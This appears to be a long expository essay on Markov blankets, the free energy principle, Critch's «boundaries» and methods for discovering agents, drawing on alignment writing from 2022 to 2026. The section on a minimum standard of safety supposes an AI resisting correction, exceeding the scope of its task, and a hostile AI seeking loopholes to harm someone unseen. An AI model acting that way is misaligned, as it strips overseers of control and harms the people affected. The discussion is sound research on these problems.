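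Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But they point out that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside. In the heated room, one could equally attribute the belief to the thermometer and heater.

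### How often the conditions hold

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the theory on weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest systems that can represent perception and action. They found that the conditions the theory requires hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". The result is algebraic, so it describes which systems qualify but doesn't give a percentage.

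For one quantity of each kind and equal noise, the correlation that remains between outside and inside once the blanket is known is approximately

¼ (*s*ₒ*s*ᵢ + *a*ₒ*a*ᵢ)

Here *s*ₒ and *s*ᵢ are the strengths with which the sensory state influences the outside and the inside, and *a*ₒ and *a*ᵢ are the corresponding strengths for the active state. Each product is nonzero when its part of the blanket influences both sides, as the coin does. If all four strengths are 0.2, the remaining correlation is about 0.02. The correlation disappears if the products happen to cancel, or if the influences run in one direction around a loop, from outside to senses to inside to actions and back. Stronger influences generally bring the dependence back even in the loop.

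The theory also needs the circulating part of the motion not to link the four kinds of state. (A leaf in a draining basin circulates as it goes round the drain, apart from its movement towards it.) This requirement excludes the one-way loop too. To meet it, Aguilera and colleagues had to remove the direct influence of the senses on the inside and of actions on the outside, and make all remaining influences between the groups equally strong both ways. The result is a chain:

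external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

Biehl and colleagues had arrived at the same chain and questioned whether "sensory" is a meaningful name for states that do not directly affect the inside. The chain also seems unlike living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are often lopsided. For example, sunlight warms a lizard, but the lizard has no comparable effect on the sun.

Even when these conditions hold, the principle may describe little of what a system does. It applies to the average motion over all the histories that lead to the same blanket state, whereas a system's next move depends on its particular history. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to the claim that a population maximizes its fitness on average, which hardly describes the behaviour of one organism. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion points away from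 it.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, agrees that the derivations are largely correct but denies that they are fatal to the principle. He conjectures that a version about whole paths instead of momentary states would recover its explanatory power. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that small linear systems are edge cases and that blankets are ubiquitous in large systems, which include most physical systems.

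Aguilera and colleagues had expected stronger or nonlinear influences to make the conditions harder to meet, but left this for later work. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines the question in two standard models of systems away from equilibrium, and its title is consistent with the critics' view. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) finds it unclear whether brains satisfy the conditions.

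The appeal to large systems also creates a problem for anyone using blankets to identify agents. *On Bayesian Mechanics* concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets. If so, having one does not distinguish an agent from anything else.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object more to how blankets are interpreted than to the derivations. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a scientist's model and "Friston blanket" for a physical boundary between an organism and its environment. They argue that nobody can infer one from the other by mathematics alone.

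In the knee-jerk network, if the brain's command is the inside, its blanket contains the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer strike, which is included because it also causes the neurons to fire. If the spinal neurons are the inside, the supposed boundary of the patient still includes another person's action. The network can't be used to tell which cause belongs to the patient, because the brain's command and the hammer strike have the same place in it. That knowledge has to come from outside the network.

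The blanket also changes with the network's level of detail. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If the network includes these steps, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket of the spinal neurons. Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that fits their data, so the blanket depends partly on what they measured. A brain scan that records thousands of neurons at a time cannot reveal a blanket around a single neuron.

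Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that researchers can treat Markov blankets either as a statistical tool or as real boundaries. The statistical use is uncontroversial but doesn't establish where a mind or an organism ends. Treating blankets as real boundaries requires further premises about what the world is like, and the case for those boundaries then depends mostly on the added premises.

One reply is that living things have boundaries whether or not a scientist draws them. *Multiscale integration* describes a cell as assembling its own membrane out of a molecular soup. The cell has to keep organizing that membrane or it will dissolve into its surroundings. This is a good reason to think that the membrane is more than a feature of a scientist's model. But the reason comes from cell biology and wouldn't follow from conditional independence alone, so anyone who gives this reply partly concedes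 that a further premise is needed.

Another reply is to give up the demand for one correct boundary. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that the boundaries blankets reveal often change over time and that a creature may have several at once. On this view, a theory that gave every creature exactly one boundary would be misleading. This reply protects the blanket account from the objection that blankets move when the model changes, but it also gives up on using blankets to determine which part of the world is the agent.

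### Many blankets in one system

Friston had raised the same issue in 2013. An animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. He thought there were probably uncountably many blankets in the universe, and asked whether this meant that lifelike behaviour is everywhere.

Later work made nesting part of the theory. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how things with blankets can assemble into a larger thing with its own blanket, at scales from single cells to human beings. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* simulates subsystems that start with a built-in expectation of being part of a blanket or inside one, and that organize themselves into blankets of blankets.

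Nesting suits bodies, since a liver cell, a liver and a person can each plausibly be given a boundary. But most possible blankets don't correspond to anything familiar. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight of the 128 subsystems in Friston's soup, and Pearl's rule assigns a blanket to each choice. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components, even if none of the blankets moves. Anyone searching for an agent therefore needs a way to rank them. Friston ranked by interconnectedness in his simulation, and he also conjectured that the blankets of living things have the lowest entropy, meaning they vary the least.

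### Stones and candle flames

Friston recognised that low entropy alone cannot distinguish an organism from a petrified stone, which also has low entropy but does not act on its environment.

The stone also has a blanket. A simple model divides it into a core, a layer around the core and an outer layer in contact with the air, each exchanging heat only with its neighbours. If those exchanges are equally strong in both directions and the noise is equal, this is exactly the chain that Aguilera and colleagues found, with the outer layer as "sensory" and the one beneath it as "active". The blanket in this model is perfect, so a stone fits the conditions better than most animals do. The core's temperature also follows the weather, so one could say that the core infers the weather.

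Defenders of the free energy principle can accept that it applies to simple linear systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* does so, but says that the principle reveals nothing particularly interesting about them. In 2020 Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg made a similar point with an engine and the mechanical governor that regulates its speed. They showed that the pair fits the theory's account of perception and action, and asked what anyone gains from describing it that way. A governor at least resembles a thermostat, which Poole and Mackworth count as an agent, whereas few people would call a stone one.

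To separate organisms from stones, Friston suggests that organisms move through many states but keep returning to a limited number of them. This would exclude a stone that sits still, but it constrains how the system's state changes, not where its boundary lies. The condition is close to Flint's idea of a system that returns to a small target set.

According to Friston, a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming through it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. (Later researchers tried to define blankets that move or change their material.) Yet a flame bent by a draught soon regains its shape, which a chipped stone never does, even though it keeps its blanket. While the wax lasts, the candle and the air around it form an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

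## Boundaries of living systems in alignment writing, 2022 to 2024

A Markov blanket alone does not distinguish an organism from a stone. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defined living systems as also acting in ways that keep their boundaries intact. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), he argued that game theory and bargaining theory lack this idea, because most formal descriptions of rational agents omit that living systems need and maintain boundaries. By a boundary he means a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders, but he excludes arbitrary rules and social norms.

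*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, from October 2022, gives the mathematical definition. A living system is a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which Critch calls its viscera, from everything else. The boundary has an active part that carries influence outward and a passive part that carries influence inward. Together, the boundary and viscera make decisions that maintain all of these properties, including the decision-making itself.

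### Viscera, actions and perceptions

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a series of states in which the probabilities of each state depend only on the state before it. Each state is a complete description of the world, not someone's simplified model of it. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.

He then splits the state into four parts: the viscera *V*, the active boundary *A*, the passive boundary *P* and the environment *E*. The viscera mainly control *A*, so *A* can be interpreted as the system's actions. The environment mainly controls *P*, so *P* can be interpreted as its perceptions. The four parts must account for the whole state without counting anything twice, but they needn't occupy separate regions of space. They correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states.

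Under this separation, the environment should not directly affect the next state of the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera should not directly affect the next state of the passive boundary or the environment. Friston's partition rules out the same four direct influences.

Critch built the mathematics from scratch because he found Friston's writing unclear about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. After finishing his second draft, he found nearly the same diagram in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote.

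### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how far the four missing influences are really missing. His measure is conditional mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), which is the number of bits that *Y* tells you about *X* if you already know *Z*. At each step *t*,

Infiltration = I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfiltration = I(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

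Critch combines the values from all time steps into one figure for infiltration and one for exfiltration, for example by taking the average or the maximum. Infiltration is zero if, once you know everything about the system and its perceptions, knowing the environment doesn't help you predict what the system will do next. In the thermostat, infiltration occurs if a draught gets into the circuits and sometimes flips the stored bit, and exfiltration occurs if the circuits warm the air slightly whenever the bit is set to "on".

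Suppose *P* and *E* are independent fair coins, and the next viscera state, *V*′, copies *P* with probability 0.9 and *E* with probability 0.1. Nothing else affects *V*′, and we can ignore the active boundary. Infiltration is then the uncertainty about *V*′ when you know only *P*, minus the uncertainty when you know both *P* and *E*.

If *P* is heads, *V*′ can be tails only if it copies *E* and *E* is tails, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The uncertainty is

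−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

Now suppose you know *E* too. Half the time it is also heads, and *V*′ is certain to be heads. The other half of the time *E* is tails, *V*′ is tails with probability 0.1, and the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. The average is 0.234 bits. The calculation is the same if *P* is tails, so

infiltration = 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits per step

If *V*′ always copied *E*, the figure would be 1 bit.

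These formulas compare the present with the next step, so they can give zero even when the blanket doesn't screen off the inside from the outside at a single moment. In the earlier coin example, the inside and the outside both copied the blanket's previous flip, so they always matched, and the blanket's present state didn't screen them off from each other. Infiltration and exfiltration are still both zero, because the present flip fully determines each side's next state.

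### Decisions that keep a boundary in being

Critch represents a system's decisions with a decision rule, which assigns probabilities to the next viscera and active boundary given the present *V*, *A* and *P*. The rule does not depend on *E*, so it describes the system as if the environment could affect its decisions only through its perceptions. Critch suggests measures of how badly the rule predicts what the system actually does, including the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's.

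In the coin example, the best rule that ignores *E* predicts that *V*′ will match *P* with probability 0.95. Its average error is 0.052 bits, the same as the infiltration, because with this measure the infiltration at any step is the smallest error that a rule ignoring the environment can have.

A rule can predict a system's decisions with low error even if those decisions are bad. "Fly towards the light" may predict a moth's behaviour perfectly until the moth burns. But the rule must also keep fitting over a period of time, and the moth's rule stops fitting when the moth dies. The system therefore has to act in ways that preserve it as the kind of thing the rule describes. Critch includes this circular condition because systems that perpetuate themselves last longer, and so become more common.

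A matching rule for the environment predicts the next *P* and *E* without using *V*. If this rule also keeps fitting, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to survive, and Critch suggests this as a definition of having a niche.

The mathematical definition covers more than the verbal description. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has fairly clear boundaries, which generally outlast those of living things. A rule that describes how heat and wear slowly change a rock may fit it for thousands of years. Critch's condition on fit requires that the rule stay valid, but not that the system's choices keep it valid. Excluding the rock would require a further test of whether it would have broken up sooner had it "chosen" differently.

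Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, even when it makes sense to say they have preferences. He also rejects the 2022 textbook's view that living systems minimize free energy. He thinks many organisms settle for good enough instead of the best, and that they persist by continuing to function as decision-makers, not by minimizing surprise. He adds that assuming energy minimization leaves out how organisms can bargain with each other, save energy and use it for other goals.

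Flint's tree was an optimizing system that he could not divide into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. Critch describes systems that have a boundary but need not be optimizers. A cell that mends a torn membrane can fit both descriptions. It returns from many damaged states to a smaller set of intact ones, so it can be an optimizing system in Flint's sense even if it minimizes nothing. A creature that avoids injury but can't heal does not return to an intact state after damage, yet it can meet Critch's definition for as long as it stays unhurt.

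### Dividing objects and factoring states

Scott Garrabrant wrote that Part 3a was his favourite read on the forum LessWrong in the past year. He had been treating screening off as symmetrical between inside and outside. He knew this was a mistake, but he learned from Critch's separate arrows how much it mattered. In the same month, Garrabrant published a distinction between two ways of marking off an agent.

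Garrabrant distinguishes two ways to separate an agent from its environment in a world made of objects that can each be in various states. The first, which he calls drawing a boundary, is to list the objects that belong to the agent and leave the rest to the environment. The second, which he calls a frame after his Cartesian frames, is to split the set of possible world states into two independent features, the state of the agent and the state of the environment, so that each combination gives exactly one world.

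Every division of objects gives a frame, but many frames can't be made this way. In the four umbrella-and-weather worlds, the two objects are the umbrella and the sky, and dividing them gives the features "umbrella or not" and "rain or sun". Another frame uses "rain or sun" and "the umbrella suits the weather or not". Each combination of these features also picks out exactly one world, but whether the umbrella suits the weather isn't the state of either object. There are three ways to describe the four worlds by two independent yes-or-no features, and only one of them follows the objects.

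Garrabrant prefers frames because anyone who starts with a list of objects has already partly divided up the world. Physics provides a workable list for a body or a country, but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, since the same gene is present in many bodies and the same algorithm may run on many machines. Even a physical organism raises this problem if something in its environment is predicting it. Garrabrant expects "informational organisms" like genes, memes and algorithms to become more powerful relative to physical ones, which makes a theory that covers them more important.

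He had also changed his mind about finite factored sets, the framework he developed after Cartesian frames. It was largely an attempt to find the one true way of factoring the world, but he now thought that several frames might be needed at once, with no deeper factoring underlying them all.

The boundaries described so far are thin, meaning that everything is either inside or outside. Critch's boundary is thick, and Garrabrant treats a thick boundary as the overlap of the inside and the outside. Suppose the inside consists of switches 1 and 2, and the outside consists of switches 2 and 3. Each side has four states, but the world has eight rather than sixteen, because the two sides must agree about switch 2. Once switch 2 is fixed, the other two can still vary freely, so switch 2 screens off the two sides from each other. This kind of screening off depends on which states are possible and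 requires no probabilities.

On this view, keeping a boundary intact means keeping the inside independent of the outside. Garrabrant uses "free will" to mean that outside features can't control the inside, and "privacy" to mean that information about the inside stays there. These correspond to low infiltration and low exfiltration, respectively.

Garrabrant doubted that every boundary splits neatly into an active and a passive part. He would define the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that carries all the information from the environment, so the two might overlap. Critch answered that his definition requires only that one side primarily control each feature. One could determine which side does by using the Shapley value, a game theory formula that divides credit for a result among its contributors.

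Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an earlier draft, but still thought that both sides or neither might control some features. A lock, for example, might need one key turned from inside and another from outside. Neither key opens it alone, so the Shapley value gives each side half the credit, and assigning the lock to *A* or *P* would be arbitrary.

Critch also disagreed with Garrabrant's terminology. He wanted "boundary" to cover both the division of objects and the division of states, because social boundaries rarely follow the arrangement of particles in space. He suggested calling the first a "partition" and the second a "factorization". Garrabrant agreed and said he wasn't happy with his own terms either.

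### Which histories count

Critch considers boundaries more fundamental than preferences, and he expects them to help different parties agree on norms. Observers can often check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, whereas they usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. One reader replied that preferences are part of the world too, and that they can be observed directly in some systems, such as a program whose source code anyone can read.

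A more serious problem for this argument is that the number of bits depends on a probability distribution over world histories. In 2024 a researcher writing as Dalcy considered how to apply Critch's measure to Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. A glider in Lenia seems to have a boundary because it would survive various disturbances, such as being shot at. But if the distribution contains only histories in which one glider crosses an empty world, so little happens that many arbitrary divisions of the world would probably also show low infiltration and exfiltration. Dalcy calls this accidental boundary-ness.

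The coin example shows the same effect. If *E* matches *P* 99% of the time instead of half the time, infiltration falls from 0.052 bits to 0.007, although *V*′ copies *E* directly just as often as before. The heated room is an extreme case if the heater's switch is the viscera and the temperature is the environment, with nothing between them. If all 42 starting states are equally likely, infiltration in the first step is about 1 bit, because the temperature almost always determines the switch's next position. If the only possible history is the run that starts at 10 degrees with the heater off, infiltration is zero however the room is divided, because everything in that history is already certain and no part can add information about another.

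Adding histories with bullets and other patterns would rule out accidental boundaries, but someone has to choose which histories to add. Dalcy thinks the distribution over histories should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. A history in which the whole world decays into noise by chance would get little weight, because no mechanism produces it. Dalcy therefore proposes starting from a causal model of those mechanisms and testing it by intervening as well as observing.

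This resembles the choice of disturbances in Flint's definition, except that Critch's measure requires choosing a distribution over histories. The count of bits is objective once people agree on that distribution, but they can't derive the distribution from the count.

### A minimum standard of safety

Critch wanted a theory of boundaries to help with several problems in AI alignment. One is corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it. In Critch's terms, a system that resists correction defends its boundary too well, and solving the problem means working out when the system should open it. Another is limiting what an AI system does in pursuit of a goal. For example, an electrician you hire may enter your home and change the wiring, but shouldn't rig your thermostat to send emails from your account. Critch hoped that natural boundaries could help define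 the scope of an AI system's work in the same way.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, made the most ambitious use of boundaries. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposed that people and AI tools build an understandable model of the world, then formally check an AI system's plans against it before anyone carries them out. The check requires a precise statement of what the plans must avoid. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that some understandable set of features would make humanity's survival very likely, without capturing everything people value. He was optimistic about this hypothesis largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

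Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, collects davidad's remarks on this idea, including his description of a "night watchman", a powerful AI that would guarantee everyone's basic security and do nothing else. Its score would equal the worst-off citizen's score, which would reflect violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in their access to natural resources. If violations alone gave three citizens scores of −1, −1 and −8, the night watchman's score would be −8, and it could improve that score only by helping the third citizen. Lakin disagreed with this way of implementing boundaries, though davidad endorsed the article as a description of what was then his best hope for the hypothesis.

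A system that only guards boundaries probably couldn't be used to prevent cancer, which develops inside a person's blanket, though it could protect people from violence and pandemics. If it enforced boundaries strictly, it might even stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, davidad says that avoiding this requires "boundary protocols", rules that let people consent to having their boundaries crossed. He considered Critch's vision of such protocols better than his own proposal, but didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

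As a starting point for distinguishing boundary crossings from violations, Critch described two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex's actions let Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch speculated that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for such exchanges, and suspected that someone could prove a theorem about this tendency.

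### Harm without infiltration

Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) simplifies Critch's model by leaving the boundary undivided. The environment affects the boundary, the boundary affects the person, and a violation is any infiltration across the person's Markov blanket. Lakin notes that no human's blanket is perfect, since viruses get in and brain waves leak out, but argues that people work to reduce the leaks.

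Lakin's simplification excludes some cases that Critch's version counts as infiltration, such as someone grabbing your hand and forcing it to sign a contract. In Critch's version this is infiltration because the environment has directly affected your active boundary, but Lakin's version allows the environment to affect any part of the boundary. Lakin acknowledges that a more thorough account would restore the division between the active boundary and the rest.

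Neither version counts harm that comes through the usual channels as infiltration. A reader of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, since cells often let viruses in, and how letting in a virus differs from taking in nutrients. If both enter through the passive boundary, infiltration can be zero for both. Critch's full definition suggests a way to distinguish them without mentioning preferences, because the cell's decision rule soon stops describing an infected cell but still describes a fed one.

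When another reader of the same article asked about a series of cases, davidad defined piercing a boundary as making a model that respects the boundary predict worse than the best similar model that allows influences to cross it. In the coin example, someone who caused the viscera to start copying *E* a tenth of the time would pierce the boundary by 0.052 bits, if one measures prediction error as before.

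| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must cover food, water and air |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an effect on the person |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
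| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Showing someone an ad that leads to a bad trade | Maybe | It depends on whether the model covers how the ad works |

Some of these answers are hard to accept as an account of safety, and davidad did not claim that boundaries gave a complete account. He called advertising and extreme persuasion a weak point of the concept. He suggested, as one remedy, forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

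A third reader described a way to hurt a man, Steve, without crossing his boundary: create minds that Steve would care about, make them suffer, and never let him find out. A rule could forbid this, but a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could look for cases nobody had thought of. The objection is weaker against davidad's plan to check an AI system's actions before it takes them than against relying on boundaries to stop a hostile AI already at large.

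### Birth, death and movement

Flint commented on Part 3a that boundaries come and go. A baby grows inside its mother and establishes its own boundaries over many years. A dying person may lose them gradually. Two people locked in a tiny closet can have little personal space, but they still need to get along. Flint would therefore ask which boundaries would be effective for a given situation and goal, rather than how to coordinate around boundaries taken as fixed.

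Critch's measure can partly represent such changes, because infiltration and exfiltration can rise or fall from one step to the next. But the same division into *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* applies at every step, so an observer could track how a baby gradually becomes separate from its mother only after deciding which features of the world, before and after birth, belong to the baby. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023), Abram Demski made a related argument, which he later withdrew, that a fixed set of variables can't follow an agent as it moves.

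Another criticism concerns the fixed series of time steps. Garrabrant thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about screening off, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't take time for granted. In the 2024 dialogue, davidad agreed that a single universal clock is inadequate. He preferred an ordering that records only which events can cause which others, and thought this might be enough for his purposes.

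### From 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Critch, Garrabrant, davidad, Demski, Lakin and others met for a workshop on possible uses of boundaries. A second workshop in April focused on the mathematics, and a talk on control theory by Nathaniel Virgo changed its direction. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how a small group went through the talk's key words and symbols and tried to work out what Virgo cared about. Its author came to think that a branch of category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures fit together, was a natural language for boundaries.

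Evan Miyazono, one of the April organizers, noted afterwards that the word "boundary" had been used for two different things. One is the surface that separates an agent's body from its surroundings. The other is the edge of the range of conditions in which the agent can survive. Flint's basin of attraction has an edge of the second kind. A system can cross this kind of edge while its surface stays intact, as when a person starves.

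In March 2024, davidad added a note saying that his 2022 plan was largely outdated and referring readers to Safeguarded AI, his programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to the dialogue with Lakin, the government had provided about £50 million for the programme over three years.

Later work draws on Critch's definition, and articles on LessWrong linked to it as recently as June 2026. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, keeps the idea of a boundary that leaks slightly, but searches for such boundaries in unlabelled data instead of starting with a named organism. Zarncke has tested the search on simple simulated agents, and says it can't yet find agents in real-world data.

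## Finding an agent's boundary in causal models and raw data, 2022 to 2025

Critch's formulas measure how much a proposed boundary leaks, but someone has to propose the boundary first. Since 2022, several researchers have instead tried to discover boundaries by experimenting on a system or analysing recordings of it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price. A rock that happens to block a pipe will not grow if someone widens the pipe, so it isn't an agent. In their view, Flint's idea of retargetability doesn't clearly show which part of an optimizing system is the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes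 where it ends up.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Three variables describe a trial: *D* is the mouse's choice, *X* is its new position, and *U* is whether it gets the cheese.

Each of these also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of *U* is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

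0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The other entries in this table come from the same calculation.

| Probability of slipping | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

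A mouse that knows about these changes will switch sides when either probability changes. The ice and the placement of the cheese therefore both influence its policy, and each gets an arrow to the policy in the causal diagram. If the experimenters move the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse goes right as before because it has had no chance to learn. They alter a mechanism variable only if they move the cheese in every trial, in which case the mouse finds out and adapts.

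The placement of the cheese doesn't directly affect a policy, so an arrow from one to the other may look odd. Kenton and colleagues show how such arrows arise when a learner repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. The machines' odds affect the first payout, which affects which machine the gambler picks next. If a modeller leaves the first round out of the diagram and merges the remaining rounds into one, the indirect route from the odds to the gambler's later policy becomes a direct arrow.

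To discover all the arrows, an experimenter takes each ordered pair of variables, varies the first while holding the rest fixed, and checks whether the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, including mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four variables.

The next step separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what helps it get that. Suppose the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to care about the ice, so its policy stops responding to the ice. This shows that the mouse's position matters only as a means to the cheese. The arrow from the placement of the cheese survives this kind of test because nothing in the diagram comes after getting the cheese, so there is no later effect to remove. That arrow disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects where the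 mouse goes. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with both properties "terminal".

A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the choice *D* is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position *X* is neither. The result is a game graph, a diagram that a modeller would normally draw after deciding who the agent is and what it wants.

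Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally, and experimenters must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. Agents must also be able to find out about each change, because a mouse that never learned that the cheese had moved would look just like the rock. The proof also assumes that only decisions adapt in the way that terminal arrows record, which comes close to assuming the definition. A member of the team, replying to readers, said that nobody can yet use the procedure to list all the agents in an environment, and that it is mainly valuable for making arguments precise.

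### The thermostat and its designers

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on at 19 degrees or below, and the room would keep getting colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

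They say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen after training, the system won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They regard the need to consider how a system came about as an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The team member who replied to readers extended the point to spinal reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and contrasted such cases with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again.

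This test separates agents from optimizing systems more sharply than most. The heated room is an optimizing system in Flint's sense because it recovers when someone opens a window, which changes the room's state but not the rules the thermostat and heater follow. Flint's definition requires a system to cope with such changes of state, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition requires it to respond when the rules change, as they do when the heater is reversed.

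The definition raises a new boundary problem, which is how much of a system's history to include. Filan's bottle cap fails the test on its own because it would not adapt to a wider bottle, but the cap and its manufacturer together pass because the manufacturer would adapt. One could go further back and include the manufacturer's customers or the evolution of people who get thirsty. An analyst has to decide which of these systems to test, and the result can depend on that choice.

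### The moving-agent argument

The mouse's variables already describe the mouse as one thing. A physicist might instead use a variable for the contents of each small region of space at each moment. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. In November 2023, Abram Demski's *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presented Sam Eisenstat's argument that these blankets cannot pick out most agents in a model like the physicist's.

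*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary on which Demski commented, illustrates this with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket encloses a fixed set of places and times. If the set includes the landing spot on the left, it contains empty air whenever the grasshopper hops right. If the set includes only places where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the first hop. Observing which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, not of one history.

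A modeller can avoid the problem by giving the grasshopper one variable for each moment, wherever it is. But building that model requires already knowing which parts of the world are the grasshopper, so the modeller doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had required a blanket to be a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two, but any variable can serve as one if it makes one part of the world independent of another. That variable can be a function of many others. For example, "the temperature at the grasshopper's skin" has a value in every history, even though the skin's location varies between histories.

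Suppose the air on each side is warm or cold with equal probability, independently of the other side. The grasshopper is equally likely to land on either side, and its next internal state copies the temperature where it lands. If you treat the temperature on the left as the grasshopper's boundary, the temperature on the right still provides 0.31 bits of information about its next state. If you treat the temperature at its skin as the boundary, neither side's temperature adds any information.

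Demski accepted the reply and marked his post as no longer endorsed. His argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he thought that dropping the assumption removed a way to tell inputs from outputs. In a causal graph, arrows that cross a blanket point inward or outward, so some of the blanket's variables can be read as inputs and others as outputs. A variable computed from many places at once has no such arrows of its own. This matters for Critch's boundaries, which were the main target of Demski's post and need a direction of influence. As a remedy, one reader suggested building a second, coarser causal model and requiring that interventions in the detailed model match interventions in the coarse one.

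Wentworth thought that some of the original objection still held, because if we knew which function of the variables was the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. I find the disagreement hard to settle in general, but Wentworth has a point in the grasshopper example.

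 Computing the temperature at the skin requires the grasshopper's position, so somebody still has to specify which matter is grasshopper.

### Labels that change over time

A boundary can also move if each piece of the world has a label that can change. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each measured element as object, boundary or environment at every moment. An element has to become part of the boundary before it can change from environment to object. If the elements were patches of space, the patch where a grasshopper landed could change from environment to boundary to object, and change back after the grasshopper left.

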